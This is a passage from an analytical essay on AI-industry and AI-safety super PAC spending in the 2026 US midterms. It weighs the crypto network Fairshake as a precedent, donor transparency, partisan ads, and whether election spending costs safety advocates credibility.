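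Gomez's loss is the exception, because a Democratic wave can't explain why a Democrat lost. The race was close enough that White still listed it as uncalled the next morning, so an ad campaign could have mattered. This loss is the populists' best evidence, but it is only one race, and an incumbent can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Safe seats distort records in the other direction, because a group can raise its win rate by giving a little money to many candidates who are certain to win. White's example is Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. Its spokesman reported wins in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could raise its win rate the same way, and its general-election money went mostly to safe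 seats.

White found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by November 4, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio. Sledge, who looked at AI groups alone, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two AI networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, many of them in districts where the other party had little chance. The November elections therefore tested only a small part of AI donors' spending.

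### Was AI money a liability?

Several candidates campaigned against AI money and did well. On the day Bores lost, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a Utah state Senate race after months of criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed proposed public ownership and governance of AI, which goes much further than Bores's law. The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* reports that he shrugged when asked whether AI groups might target him, saying "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" Alliance for a Better Future then spent about $1 million on his opponent, and El-Sayed won the Senate seat.

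These wins show that candidates could attack AI money and still win. It is harder to show that accepting the money cost anyone votes. Rutinel, Brooks, Wiener and Moskowitz all won with support from one network or the other. Graham lost, but her opponent called her "Data Center Darline," which attacked her position on a local issue as much as her donors. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) attributes the industry's heavy spending on her to its desperation to keep its allies in a hostile climate. If so, she was in trouble before the money arrived. A better test would be whether Graham ran behind other Republicans on the same ballot, and whether the gap was widest among voters who had heard about her donors.

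Voters were much clearer about data centers, which they opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes are good evidence that the industry was unpopular, but not that its donations were, because a resident who doesn't want a giant building using the local water supply may not know or care who funds Leading the Future.

The donors' own behavior may be more informative. Sledge reports that industry observers saw the retreat from contested races as a sign that the super PACs knew the public had turned against AI. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, which is surprising if it believed its ads could save its allies. But it may have been saving for 2028, and even if the spending was ineffective, it wasn't necessarily harmful.

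"Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic," Guardrails Alliance said after the election. If it succeeds, candidates will start refusing help from Leading the Future, which would please the whole safety side. But some would probably refuse help from Public First too, because its best-known donor is an AI company, and Bores's rivals have already shown how easily an opponent can use that. Some of Guardrails Alliance's own funders are researchers at AI companies, so they are paying to persuade the public that people like them shouldn't fund politics.

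The attacks also fell mostly on Republicans. By Rouhandeh's count, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking them and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First did support some Republicans, but a Republican voter who saw an attack ad from the safety side probably saw one aimed at a Republican.

### Did candidates avoid the subject?

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the spending drove some politicians away from AI. Leicht writes in *The Flood*, published after the New York primary, that AI money tends to turn every race it touches into a race about AI. Candidates who don't want that avoid the issue, Leicht says, and congressional leaders encourage members not to take a stand on it. The criticism is more credible because Leicht supports political spending on AI safety and wants more of it, through a wider range of groups. But Leicht names no candidate who went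 silent, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Leicht thinks safety-side groups add to the problem. When Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a federal AI law that would override many state laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the bill's safety provisions and linked overriding state laws to murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. A legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the main safety groups on other questions could reasonably decide to avoid the subject.

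By the fall, many candidates were talking about AI in some form. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had aired ads against tech companies or data centers. This makes a general silence unlikely, though Leicht may have described the early summer accurately, before candidates saw how well the subject was polling.

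Both accounts could also be true of different parts of the subject. Attacking data centers was popular, and candidates could do it without taking a position on whether AI systems might escape human control or how advanced models should be tested. If heavy spending led candidates to treat AI as a fight over electricity bills and billionaires, warnings of catastrophe may have lost influence even as AI became a bigger issue. Testing this would require comparing what candidates said about catastrophic risk in races with and without AI money, not just counting ads about data centers.

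### What people made of the vote

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," and Carson said "We showed our might." Leading the Future promised a multi-cycle effort, the same phrase Tom Steyer's strategist used about Steyer's losing climate campaign in 2014. Public First has a point about the industry's losses, but it left out the defeats of its own Republicans, which matter a good deal for a network that wants both parties to take up the issue.

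The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, was more careful. In the center's newsletter, *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called the results a success for advocates of regulation but said it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional races. They cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but noted that more said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. In June, a Blue Rose Research survey had ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance. Voters may have come to care more about AI by November, but it is also much easier to call an issue a major factor than to rank it above others.

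Commentators disagreed about how much AI had mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* for Time, argued that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. Hashim thought AI hadn't decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, went furthest, calling the election a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguished among AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions, and the election's effect on policy. The distinction is useful because AI was certainly prominent in the campaign, and Congress will probably be friendlier to regulation, but neither fact means that many people voted on AI.

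Hashim's reasons for expecting a strong federal law also have little to do with whether the warnings are believable. He points to the size of the Democratic majorities, Republicans who are readier to defy Trump, and members of Congress who are less afraid of the industry's super PACs. These conditions could help the safety side pass a law without convincing anyone else that AI is dangerous.

Most headlines after the vote were about data centers and the power of tech companies. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) is typical of the mood, and In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* makes a similar argument about tech executives' money in both parties. The press had covered the New York primary as a contest between two companies, but in November it described the public against the industry. This was better for the safety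 side's candidates but left Anthropic, as an AI company, on the unpopular side. Neither account gave readers much reason to reconsider whether the warnings were true.

One Republican response addressed AI safety more directly. *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) argued that the party had lost ground on the issue and could win it by 2028 if it wrote Trump's AI accord into law. Spicer was Trump's first White House press secretary and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic's donors. If other Republicans agree with him, the parties may compete over who is more serious about AI safety, which the climate movement never managed to bring about. But this is only one op-ed, published two days after a historic defeat, when politicians are unusually willing to reconsider their positions.

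## What would be lost by staying out of elections?

Defenders of safety-side spending argue that a warning achieves nothing unless people in office act on it, and that few legislators will act if a rich industry can end their careers for it. Suppose everyone who fears an AI catastrophe had stayed out of the 2026 campaign and kept the public's full trust. Most voters and most of Congress might believe them. Members of the House could still vote down a safety bill they privately favored, because the industry might spend $10 million attacking any member who supported it and nobody would pay to answer the ads.

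The main evidence for this argument is what the crypto industry did in 2024.

### The crypto precedent

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had long wondered why American politics involved so little money, given how much governments can affect an industry. Americans spent more than twice as much on almonds in 2018 as on that year's elections. Until 2024, he explains, most industries gave modest sums to likely winners and hoped that legislators would take their calls. The pro-Israel group AIPAC had much more influence because it also spent heavily against a few opponents and every other member of Congress knew it.

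Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, combined the two methods and raised far more than other industries did. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple each gave roughly $40 million or more. Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* puts crypto groups' spending on the 2024 elections at more than $133 million, over half of it in five races. (Alexander's larger figure of $260 million is for money raised.)

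| Candidate | Race | Crypto spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (R) | Ohio Senate | $40.1 million for | Won |
| Elissa Slotkin (D) | Michigan Senate | $10.0 million for | Won |
| Katie Porter (D) | California Senate | $10.0 million against | Lost the primary |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | Arizona Senate | $10.0 million for | Won |
| Dan Helmer (D) | Virginia 10th | $4.0 million for | Lost the primary |

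Porter's defeat greatly strengthened Fairshake's reputation. Its ads accused her of mistreating her staff and didn't mention crypto, and she finished third. Alexander calls her a critic of crypto, but Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, reports that she hadn't taken any real position on it. If Mueller is right, other legislators had even more reason to worry, since saying little about crypto hadn't protected her.

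Fairshake's reputation far exceeded the evidence of its effect on elections. Alexander concedes that Porter might have lost anyway. AIPAC or its employees also put money into 61 of the 65 congressional races that Fairshake's groups entered, though a lot of overlap was inevitable because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year. In New York, Fairshake began spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman a month after AIPAC's super PAC did, and spent about a fifth as much. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it had entered many races for the headlines, because they looked like sure wins. Fairshake denied this.

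Bernie Moreno's win in Ohio is also hard to attribute to the industry's money. AIPAC didn't spend against his opponent, Sherrod Brown, but Donald Trump carried the state easily on the same day. Senator Tim Scott still credited the industry, saying it had "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate." Two years later, in a better year for Democrats, the industry spent even more, $64 million, to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won.

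Still, deterrence depends on what legislators believe, and for a while many seem to have believed in this threat. A crypto advocate told Mueller that the aim was to build a "mystique" that made crossing the industry look politically fatal. At one point in the 2026 cycle, according to White, crypto super PACs had $221 million on hand and had spent only $3 million. In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. Several members whom Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted it. Trump supported crypto too, so the spending doesn't explain all of the industry's success.

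The threats also made enemies. In March 2026, the Center for Political Accountability's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* warned that a Democratic House would be far less likely to write favorable rules for an industry that had spent millions to defeat Democrats.

### The same plan for AI

Leading the Future drew on Fairshake's backers and staff as well as its method. Andreessen Horowitz helped fund both networks, and Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Fairshake's network, became Leading the Future's co-leader. Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, also gave to Leading the Future, although he had been furious with Fairshake a year earlier, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025).

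Like Fairshake, Leading the Future rewards likely winners. Fox News reported that it would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement. It also makes an example of a few opponents. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version of the RAISE Act. The group supports the version that became law after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. Legislators may therefore have much more to fear from the group if they sponsor a strict AI law than a mild one.

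If the safety side stayed out of elections, the likely result would be a weaker law rather than no law. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws, and Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach. But a weaker law might leave out the provisions that matter most for preventing catastrophe, such as a power to block a dangerous model.

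The threat of attack ads works even though most voters want AI rules, because few of them choose a candidate based on that issue. Voters who see the ads never learn that AI was the reason for them, but the targeted legislator and other legislators do.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how much influence a donor can gain by threatening to fund a candidate's opponent. Suppose a group gives a strong candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support its policy. In the model, she offers as much support as she would for a $12,000 gift with no threat attached, though only $2,000 appears in the public record. This could explain how the sugar industry kept a program worth over $1 billion a year to it while its committees gave $2.8 million over two years. Legal limits on contributions weaken such threats in the model,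 but super PACs have no such limits.

The theory is hard to test because most of the influence it describes involves no payment. Chamon and Kaplan found that in House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that gave to both parties rarely funded both candidates in the same race and gave mainly to candidates who won easily. That fits their model, but groups that only wanted friends in office would probably behave much the same way. The model also has just one interest group, so it can't show what happens when a rival group promises to defend the candidates the first one threatens.

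### A legislator's arithmetic

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to support an AI safety bill. Most of her voters like the bill but few will base their vote on it, so supporting it raises her chance of re-election by 1 percentage point. If she were certain that the danger was serious, she would give up 2 points to pass the bill. Like the listener in the earlier Bayesian example, she thinks there is a 53% chance that it is, so she would give up 0.53 × 2, or about 1.1 points.

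The industry can afford 10 attacks. Fifty legislators are considering the bill, so her chance of being attacked is 20%. She would lose 15 points from an unanswered attack, so her expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. Supporting the bill would leave her 0.9 points worse off overall, so she votes no. If the other 49 are in the same position, the bill fails and the industry doesn't have to run any ads.

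Now a safety-side network promises to answer any attack on her, which would cut the damage from 15 points to 5. Her expected loss falls to 1 point. But suppose she also trusts the people who issue the warnings less because they fund campaigns, and her belief in the danger drops to 38%. Her conviction is then worth only about 0.8 points. Supporting the bill now leaves her 0.8 points better off, so she votes yes even though she finds the warning less convincing.

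| Situation | Votes gained | Conviction | Expected cost of attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No industry money | +1 | +1.1 | 0 | +2.1 |
| Industry money, no defense | +1 | +1.1 | −3 | −0.9 |
| Industry money, promised defense | +1 | +0.8 | −1 | +0.8 |
| The same, but her party's voters now oppose the bill | −1 | +0.8 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Industry money, no defense, voters care a lot about AI | +5 | +1.1 | −3 | +3.1 |

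The fourth row shows the danger for the safety side. If its spending helps make AI a partisan issue, a legislator in the wrong party will vote no, however well the network defends her. In the last row, she votes yes without help because voters' concern about AI outweighs the threat.

The result also depends on how many legislators support the bill. With no defense, the legislator would still vote yes if her chance of becoming a target were below about 14%. Since the industry can afford only 10 attacks, the bill would need 73 supporters to bring her risk that low. With a promised defense, 29 would be enough. In practice the industry would single out the bill's sponsors, as it did with Bores, so they need protection much more than someone who quietly votes for it.

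Public First describes its aim in similar terms. In a June statement quoted by Axios, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

The blogger danieleth gives several reasons why the defense could cost less than the attack. The first ads in a primary make a candidate known, while later ones have to persuade people who already know the candidate, so a smaller budget achieves more per dollar. If donors are ready to help on both sides, a politician has less reason to worry about money and more reason to do what voters want. Voters want regulation, so the safety side would win without matching the industry's spending. Legislators also already knew that AI companies could pay for attacks, but they had not known that there could be a well-funded defender.

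Danieleth's argument supports defending legislators under attack, but Public First has done more than that. In February 2026 it asked candidates for federal and state office to fill in a questionnaire on AI, and its Republican arm was already running ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) described both networks as preparing to reward or punish candidates. The prospect of reward or punishment could add to the silence that Leicht thinks AI money has caused.

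### A law without believers

The safety side can also argue that credibility matters only if it helps prevent a catastrophe. If the reputations of people who warn of one can't change any votes in Congress, those people may as well risk them by getting involved in elections. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years will find this especially persuasive, because it would be too late to use their reputations in 2035.

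Critics reply that a law won't last if the warning behind it has been discredited. A network might get a bill through Congress by making it safe for members to support, but the next Congress can repeal the law or cut the budget for enforcing it. Something similar has already happened with climate agreements, which presidents of one party have joined and presidents of the other have left.

AI safety laws also depend on trust more than many other laws do. A pollution limit specifies what a factory must do, but a power to block dangerous AI models has no effect until an official decides that a particular model is dangerous. The developer will be insisting that the model is safe, and the official may be relying on the word of the same researchers. If the official sees those researchers as a political faction, the law may go unused even when a model is dangerous.

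Some laws reduce the need to trust the people warning about AI. If developers must publish test results and give outside evaluators access, later warnings can draw on evidence that people can check, whoever funded the law's supporters. This makes it easier to justify risking some credibility for a law that requires transparency and testing than for one that gives officials wide discretion.

### What campaign money achieves

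Political scientists have mostly failed to find that contributions buy legislators' votes, and one study that Chamon and Kaplan cite estimated that policymakers would give up $98 in contributions to avoid $1 of harm to the public. But these studies cover money that donors actually gave, so they could easily miss the effect of a spending threat that nobody had to carry out.

Advertising has a small but real effect on elections. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes research by Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a co-author on television ads from 2000 to 2018. They found that ads work mainly by changing opinions of the candidates and do little to raise turnout. An ad for a House or Senate candidate moved two to four times as many votes as one for a presidential candidate, because voters know less about congressional candidates. Vavreck said the effects "are small and go away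 quickly," but can still matter in a close race.

A 15-point loss from one attack is therefore probably too high an estimate for most general elections. If the true figure were 5 points, the legislator in the example would vote yes without any protection. But the research covers general elections. Attack ads probably do more damage in primaries, because voters can't use party labels to choose and the primary may be the only serious race for an incumbent in a safe seat.

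The results from 2026 suggest that even primary attacks often fail. Fortune (2026) reports that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois, and she still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. White also cites two House candidates, La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida, who survived attacks of $2.5 million and $2.1 million. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent over the cycle backed losing candidates. White thinks that much of Fairshake's power came from legislators' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

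The November results showed that AI money also did badly once voters cared about AI. But Public First and its allies were spending on the other side, so we can't tell from 2026 what would have happened if they had stayed out. Crypto is a closer test of staying out, because no network of similar size was campaigning for crypto regulation. Fairshake still lost its most expensive race.

The public doesn't follow everything a legislature does, either. Voters may punish a politician who sides with a data center developer, but very few will hear that a committee has cut the penalties in a transparency law. Industry money probably has the most influence over details like these, which often determine whether a safety law works.

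### Matching dollar for dollar

Each side's spending can also draw more money from the other. Public First formed in response to Leading the Future and planned to spend $50 million to $100 million. By June 2026, Axios reported, Public First Action had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers attributed to anger at the industry's attacks. Anthropic gave another $20 million the following month. danieleth had suggested that safety donors match the industry's spending and get more for each dollar.

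Suppose each side's influence depends on its share of the spending. Two networks would then have equal influence whether each spent $50 million or $500 million. The extra $900 million in combined spending would give neither side an advantage, but neither could safely cut back alone. A promise to defend against attacks can avoid some of this waste, because the defender pays only if an attack comes. The promise works better if it is limited to defense, since the industry would otherwise see a bigger safety fund as a reason to enlarge its own.

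A spending race would probably favor the industry. Alexander notes that Leading the Future had about 2% as much money as the almond industry, so it has plenty of room to grow. The safety side could keep up mainly by relying on people who became rich from AI. The likely donors, according to danieleth, are early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic itself. Escalation would make the safety side more dependent on the donors whose motives the public has most reason to question.

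So far, spending has escalated more slowly than this logic suggests. Both networks raised more over the year but pulled back sharply from contested races in the fall, and Leading the Future finished with money unspent. Donors evidently don't spend everything they can just because a rival might.

### Other ways to influence Congress

Lobbying is the most obvious alternative. If it works as Hall and Deardorff describe, safety groups can help an ally write a better bill without joining any campaign. They could also persuade supporters to announce their positions on the same day, which in the example would protect 73 of them without the safety side spending anything. But a lobbyist can't do much for a bill's sponsor facing $8 million in attack ads.

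Public education can weaken the threat by making voters care more about AI. Anthropic (2026) described its second gift to Public First Action, which can't be spent on elections, as one way to raise the salience of AI policy. In the example, making AI matter more to voters helps the bill more than a promised defense does. But the education has to be about catastrophic risk, because much of the attention to AI in 2026 went to data centers and jobs.

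Volunteering costs even less, and people can do it openly without being rich. Experiments suggest that canvassers change few votes in general elections, so volunteers probably can't offset a large advertising campaign. They may be more useful at a legislator's town hall, where a few dozen well-informed constituents can show that people are following the bill.

Small personal donations are a middle case. Alexander notes that candidates prefer direct donations, which the law limited to $7,000 per donor, to super PAC money, which they can't control. If 1,000 members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI, each gave $7,000 to candidates, they would give $7 million in total, about as much as any cause can raise this way. But these donations are still campaign money, and Alexander warns donors that giving to Democrats could make it harder for them to work in a Republican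 administration. He also says the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX brought down the movement's early political organization and made later efforts harder.

### When abstaining is the better choice

Electoral spending is easiest to justify when legislators would support a safety bill if they didn't face a credible threat from the industry, and when a defender could reduce that threat enough to change their votes. If the industry isn't attacking anyone, or voters already care enough to protect the bill's supporters, the spending damages credibility and achieves little. The same is true if the industry can outspend any defender, or if legislators doubt the danger so much that they would vote no even in a safe seat. If the spending would turn one party's voters against the cause, it could lose more votes in Congress than it protects.

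By these standards, the case for spending was stronger in late 2025 than after the midterms. Fairshake still looked unbeatable then, few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, and Bores was about to face months of attack ads. Legislators have since seen the side backed by crypto and AI money lose important races. If another network without ties to AI companies were willing to defend legislators, Anthropic's executives could stay out of elections without doing the bill much harm.

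Abstaining also makes more sense for some people than for others. An investor whom nobody consults about AI can donate without risking much credibility. A computer scientist who testifies before congressional committees may do more for a safety bill by keeping their trust than by giving $7,000 to a campaign.

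## Do some ways of spending cost less credibility than others?

People who decide to fund campaigns still choose who gives, whether to name the donors, what the ads say and which candidates benefit. Some choices probably protect the credibility of warnings about catastrophic risk better than others, but a choice that weakens one criticism often strengthens another.

| Choice | Charge it may ease | What it may make worse | Main support |
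|---|---|---|---|
| Name every donor | Regulatory capture | Draws attention to donors who work at AI companies | Reasoning, press coverage |
| Leave AI out of the ads | Partisan sorting | Looks covert once reporters notice | Research on party cues, for the benefit only |
| Keep researchers out of campaigns | Interest-group positioning | Leaves the giving to executives and investors | Experiments on scientists who take sides |
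| Give to both parties | Partisan sorting | Looks like buying influence | Judgment |
| Spread money over many funds | Interest-group positioning | Looks like a set of front groups | Judgment, and one primary |

### Naming the donors

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Early in the campaign, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the group had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it wouldn't name. Anthropic was the non-profit's only publicly known donor and had barred it from using the gift in elections, so the money must have come from other donors.

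The sum has since more than quadrupled. The non-profit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The three super PACs raised about $29.7 million through September, based on the totals in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and excluding transfers among them. Roughly four-fifths of the money therefore came through the non-profit, and voters can't identify its source.

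Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name. He told Transformer that using a non-profit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard." It is, since the main congressional super PACs also take money from allied non-profits, but that is a weak defense for a network that wants the public to see it as more open than its opponents. Transformer conceded that transparency about AI companies and transparency about campaign finance serve different purposes. The first helps people judge a possible catastrophe, and the second helps prevent corruption.

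Leading the Future names all its donors. It also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't name its donors but wasn't passing money to super PACs when Transformer checked. The industry side's openness also has limits. Greg and Anna Brockman give in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending as a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Leading the Future's two affiliates used shell companies to hide whom they were paying. If the complaint is right, the industry network conceals some of its spending even though it is open about its donors.

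Public First's secrecy about its donors probably hurts it most when it is accused of regulatory capture. Anthropic is the non-profit's only publicly known donor, so reporters tend to treat the whole network as Anthropic's. Brad Carson's best answer is that non-governmental organizations gave $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, but nobody can check this because the group declines to discuss its donors. Skeptics may also infer that the group would name its donors if the names were reassuring.

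That inference could be unfair, because donors have other reasons to want privacy, such as a future job in government. Naming them also draws attention to their employers. When federal filings revealed Dario Amodei's gift, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) led with his job. If most of the unnamed donors turned out to work at Anthropic, a full list would confirm what critics already say. Public First Action could publish a breakdown by type of employer without naming individuals, which would answer the question about Anthropic and still protect most donors. People would have to trust its figures, though an outside auditor could check them.

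### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican arm called a candidate in Texas a "MAGA warrior." Public First's affiliates similarly ran ads in Texas for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred that took opposite attitudes to Donald Trump.

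The committees' names also obscure their links to the AI industry, as the Texas Tribune (2026) noted of groups such as Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Wieder, in the Los Angeles Times, found the ads so generic that an AI might have written them. One ad he cites quotes Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported.

An ad that leaves out AI has the advantage of giving voters no party cue about it. The pro-Bores ad about Trump's megadonors did mention AI, and it also gave Republicans a cue about whose side the regulators were on.

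The disadvantage is that a donor who says AI could kill millions, and then pays for a commercial about loyalty to Trump, is concealing why they care about the race, though they aren't lying about AI. The same donor may also be paying for the opposite message in a nearby district. Reporters will see both ads, even if few voters do. Nobody has tested how much this reduces trust in the donor's warning about AI.

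These ads also can't make AI policy a standard campaign topic, which Public First Action told Axios in February it wanted to do. A candidate who wins by campaigning on health care has no mandate to regulate AI, and may never have had to explain a position on it.

### The campaign against Lori Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Carson also leads, took a different approach in June, when it ran ads about AI policy in Democrat Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had written the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that came before their FRONTIER Act. According to Leicht, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the government's center for testing AI. In exchange, it would have overridden many state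 laws on AI development.

Leicht complains that the ads attacked the second half of this bargain and ignored the first. MacKenzie's announcement, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, fits that description, since its themes are children's safety, civil rights and privacy. But ARI announced the ads on a Monday, when Trahan had said publicly that she was working on a bill, and the draft came out later that week. ARI could hardly have used the first ads to address provisions that the public hadn't seen, although it may have known roughly what was coming. Leicht also admits to liking the draft, so the complaint comes from someone who wanted the bill to get a better hearing.

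It was reasonable for someone worried about catastrophe to oppose the bill. Carson argued that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, and that states have often acted on technology when Congress didn't. A person who expects new dangers every year might well want state legislatures to remain free to respond.

Still, it was possible to oppose preemption and give the bill credit. Brendan Steinhauser, head of another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, rejected the preemption clause but praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Listeners could tell from this that he cares about catastrophe, which they couldn't have learned about ARI from its ads alone.

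The choice of message helped counter the charge of regulatory capture. ARI's partners included Public Citizen and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible, and more than 130 organizations later signed Demand Progress's letter against the bill. Signers such as the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity have no stake in Anthropic's profits. But the coalition agrees on little beyond opposing preemption. As Leicht points out, most of its members would never accept preemption in return for strong rules on catastrophic risk, so a group that relies on them may find it hard to take such a deal later.

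The campaign was also partisan in tone. In ARI's announcement, Carson said the Trump administration would love to see a Democrat advance its plan. That message probably worked well on Massachusetts Democrats, but it clashes with the Republican ads from Carson's other organization, which promoted their candidates' closeness to Trump.

### Keeping research apart from campaigning

In March 2024 the consulting firm Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the State Department for $250,000, on the national security risks of advanced AI. On the same day, Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, launched Americans for AI Safety, which he said was the first AI safety super PAC as far as he knew. Beall had co-founded Gladstone and recently left as its chief executive. His partner in the super PAC was Steinhauser, a Republican consultant.

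Jeremie Harris, another Gladstone founder, told VentureBeat that the State Department had asked the firm to be a neutral source of technical analysis and that the firm had no say in when Beall launched. Beall himself linked the report to his launch, praising the report and saying, "now, the real work begins."

VentureBeat's reporter found the timing strange, but the critics quoted in the article had other objections. Some thought the report's survey was unscientific, and one pointed to a co-author's interest in the "paperclip maximizer," a thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make paper clips. So there is little sign that the super PAC measurably harmed the report. But the overlap gave readers a reason to wonder whether the authors had reached their conclusions with a campaign in mind, and Beall would have lost almost nothing by waiting a few months.

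Separation is harder when the donors are working researchers. Jan Leike leads alignment research at Anthropic, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike gave $400,000 to the Public First super PAC. Transformer's tracker also lists $100,000 from Leike to the super PAC's Democratic affiliate, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $100,000 to its Republican affiliate. Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher, gave just over $1 million in total. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) also lists Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of the research group Redwood among donors to the safety side.

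In the experiments on scientists, people lost trust in those who took a party's side and, to a lesser degree, in their colleagues, which gives these donors a reason for caution. The loss of trust matters most when a researcher like Leike reports something outsiders can't check.

Yet researchers' gifts are also the best evidence against the capture charge. Todor Markov of Meta's AI lab gave $50,000 to each of Public First's party affiliates, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000 to its lead super PAC, according to Transformer. Anthropic's commercial interests can't easily explain a gift from someone at a rival company, unless that person owns Anthropic shares from an earlier job. If all such researchers stopped giving, the remaining donors would mostly be executives, investors and people whose names aren't public, and the capture charge would look stronger.

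A research organization could reduce the conflict of interest by asking the staff who speak for its findings not to donate, while leaving others free to do so. Many newsrooms have a similar rule for reporters. This policy wouldn't persuade anyone who distrusts the whole organization, but it would let the person presenting a test result to Congress truthfully say they hadn't donated to anyone in the room.

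### Giving to both parties

Public First has a committee for each party, and its Democratic arm outspent its Republican arm only because of one race. The Democratic arm spent $18.5 million on independent expenditures and the Republican arm $7.9 million, but $15 million of the Democratic money went to supporting Bores in a Manhattan primary. In all other races combined, the network spent more than twice as much through its Republican arm. Whether people see the network as favoring Democrats therefore depends on whether they followed that primary.

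The network also tried to raise the profile of Republican allies outside its candidate ads. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that Public First Action would start with more than $7 million in advertising featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, who it said had all backed guardrails on AI. This may do more to counter partisan sorting than helping little-known Republicans win primaries, because Republican voters already know and trust some of these politicians.

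Donalds is an odd choice if the aim is to show who takes AI risk seriously. Leading the Future funded a PAC supporting his campaign for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026). Both networks may have had good reasons to seek his goodwill, but a voter can't learn much about a politician's views on AI from support that comes from both sides.

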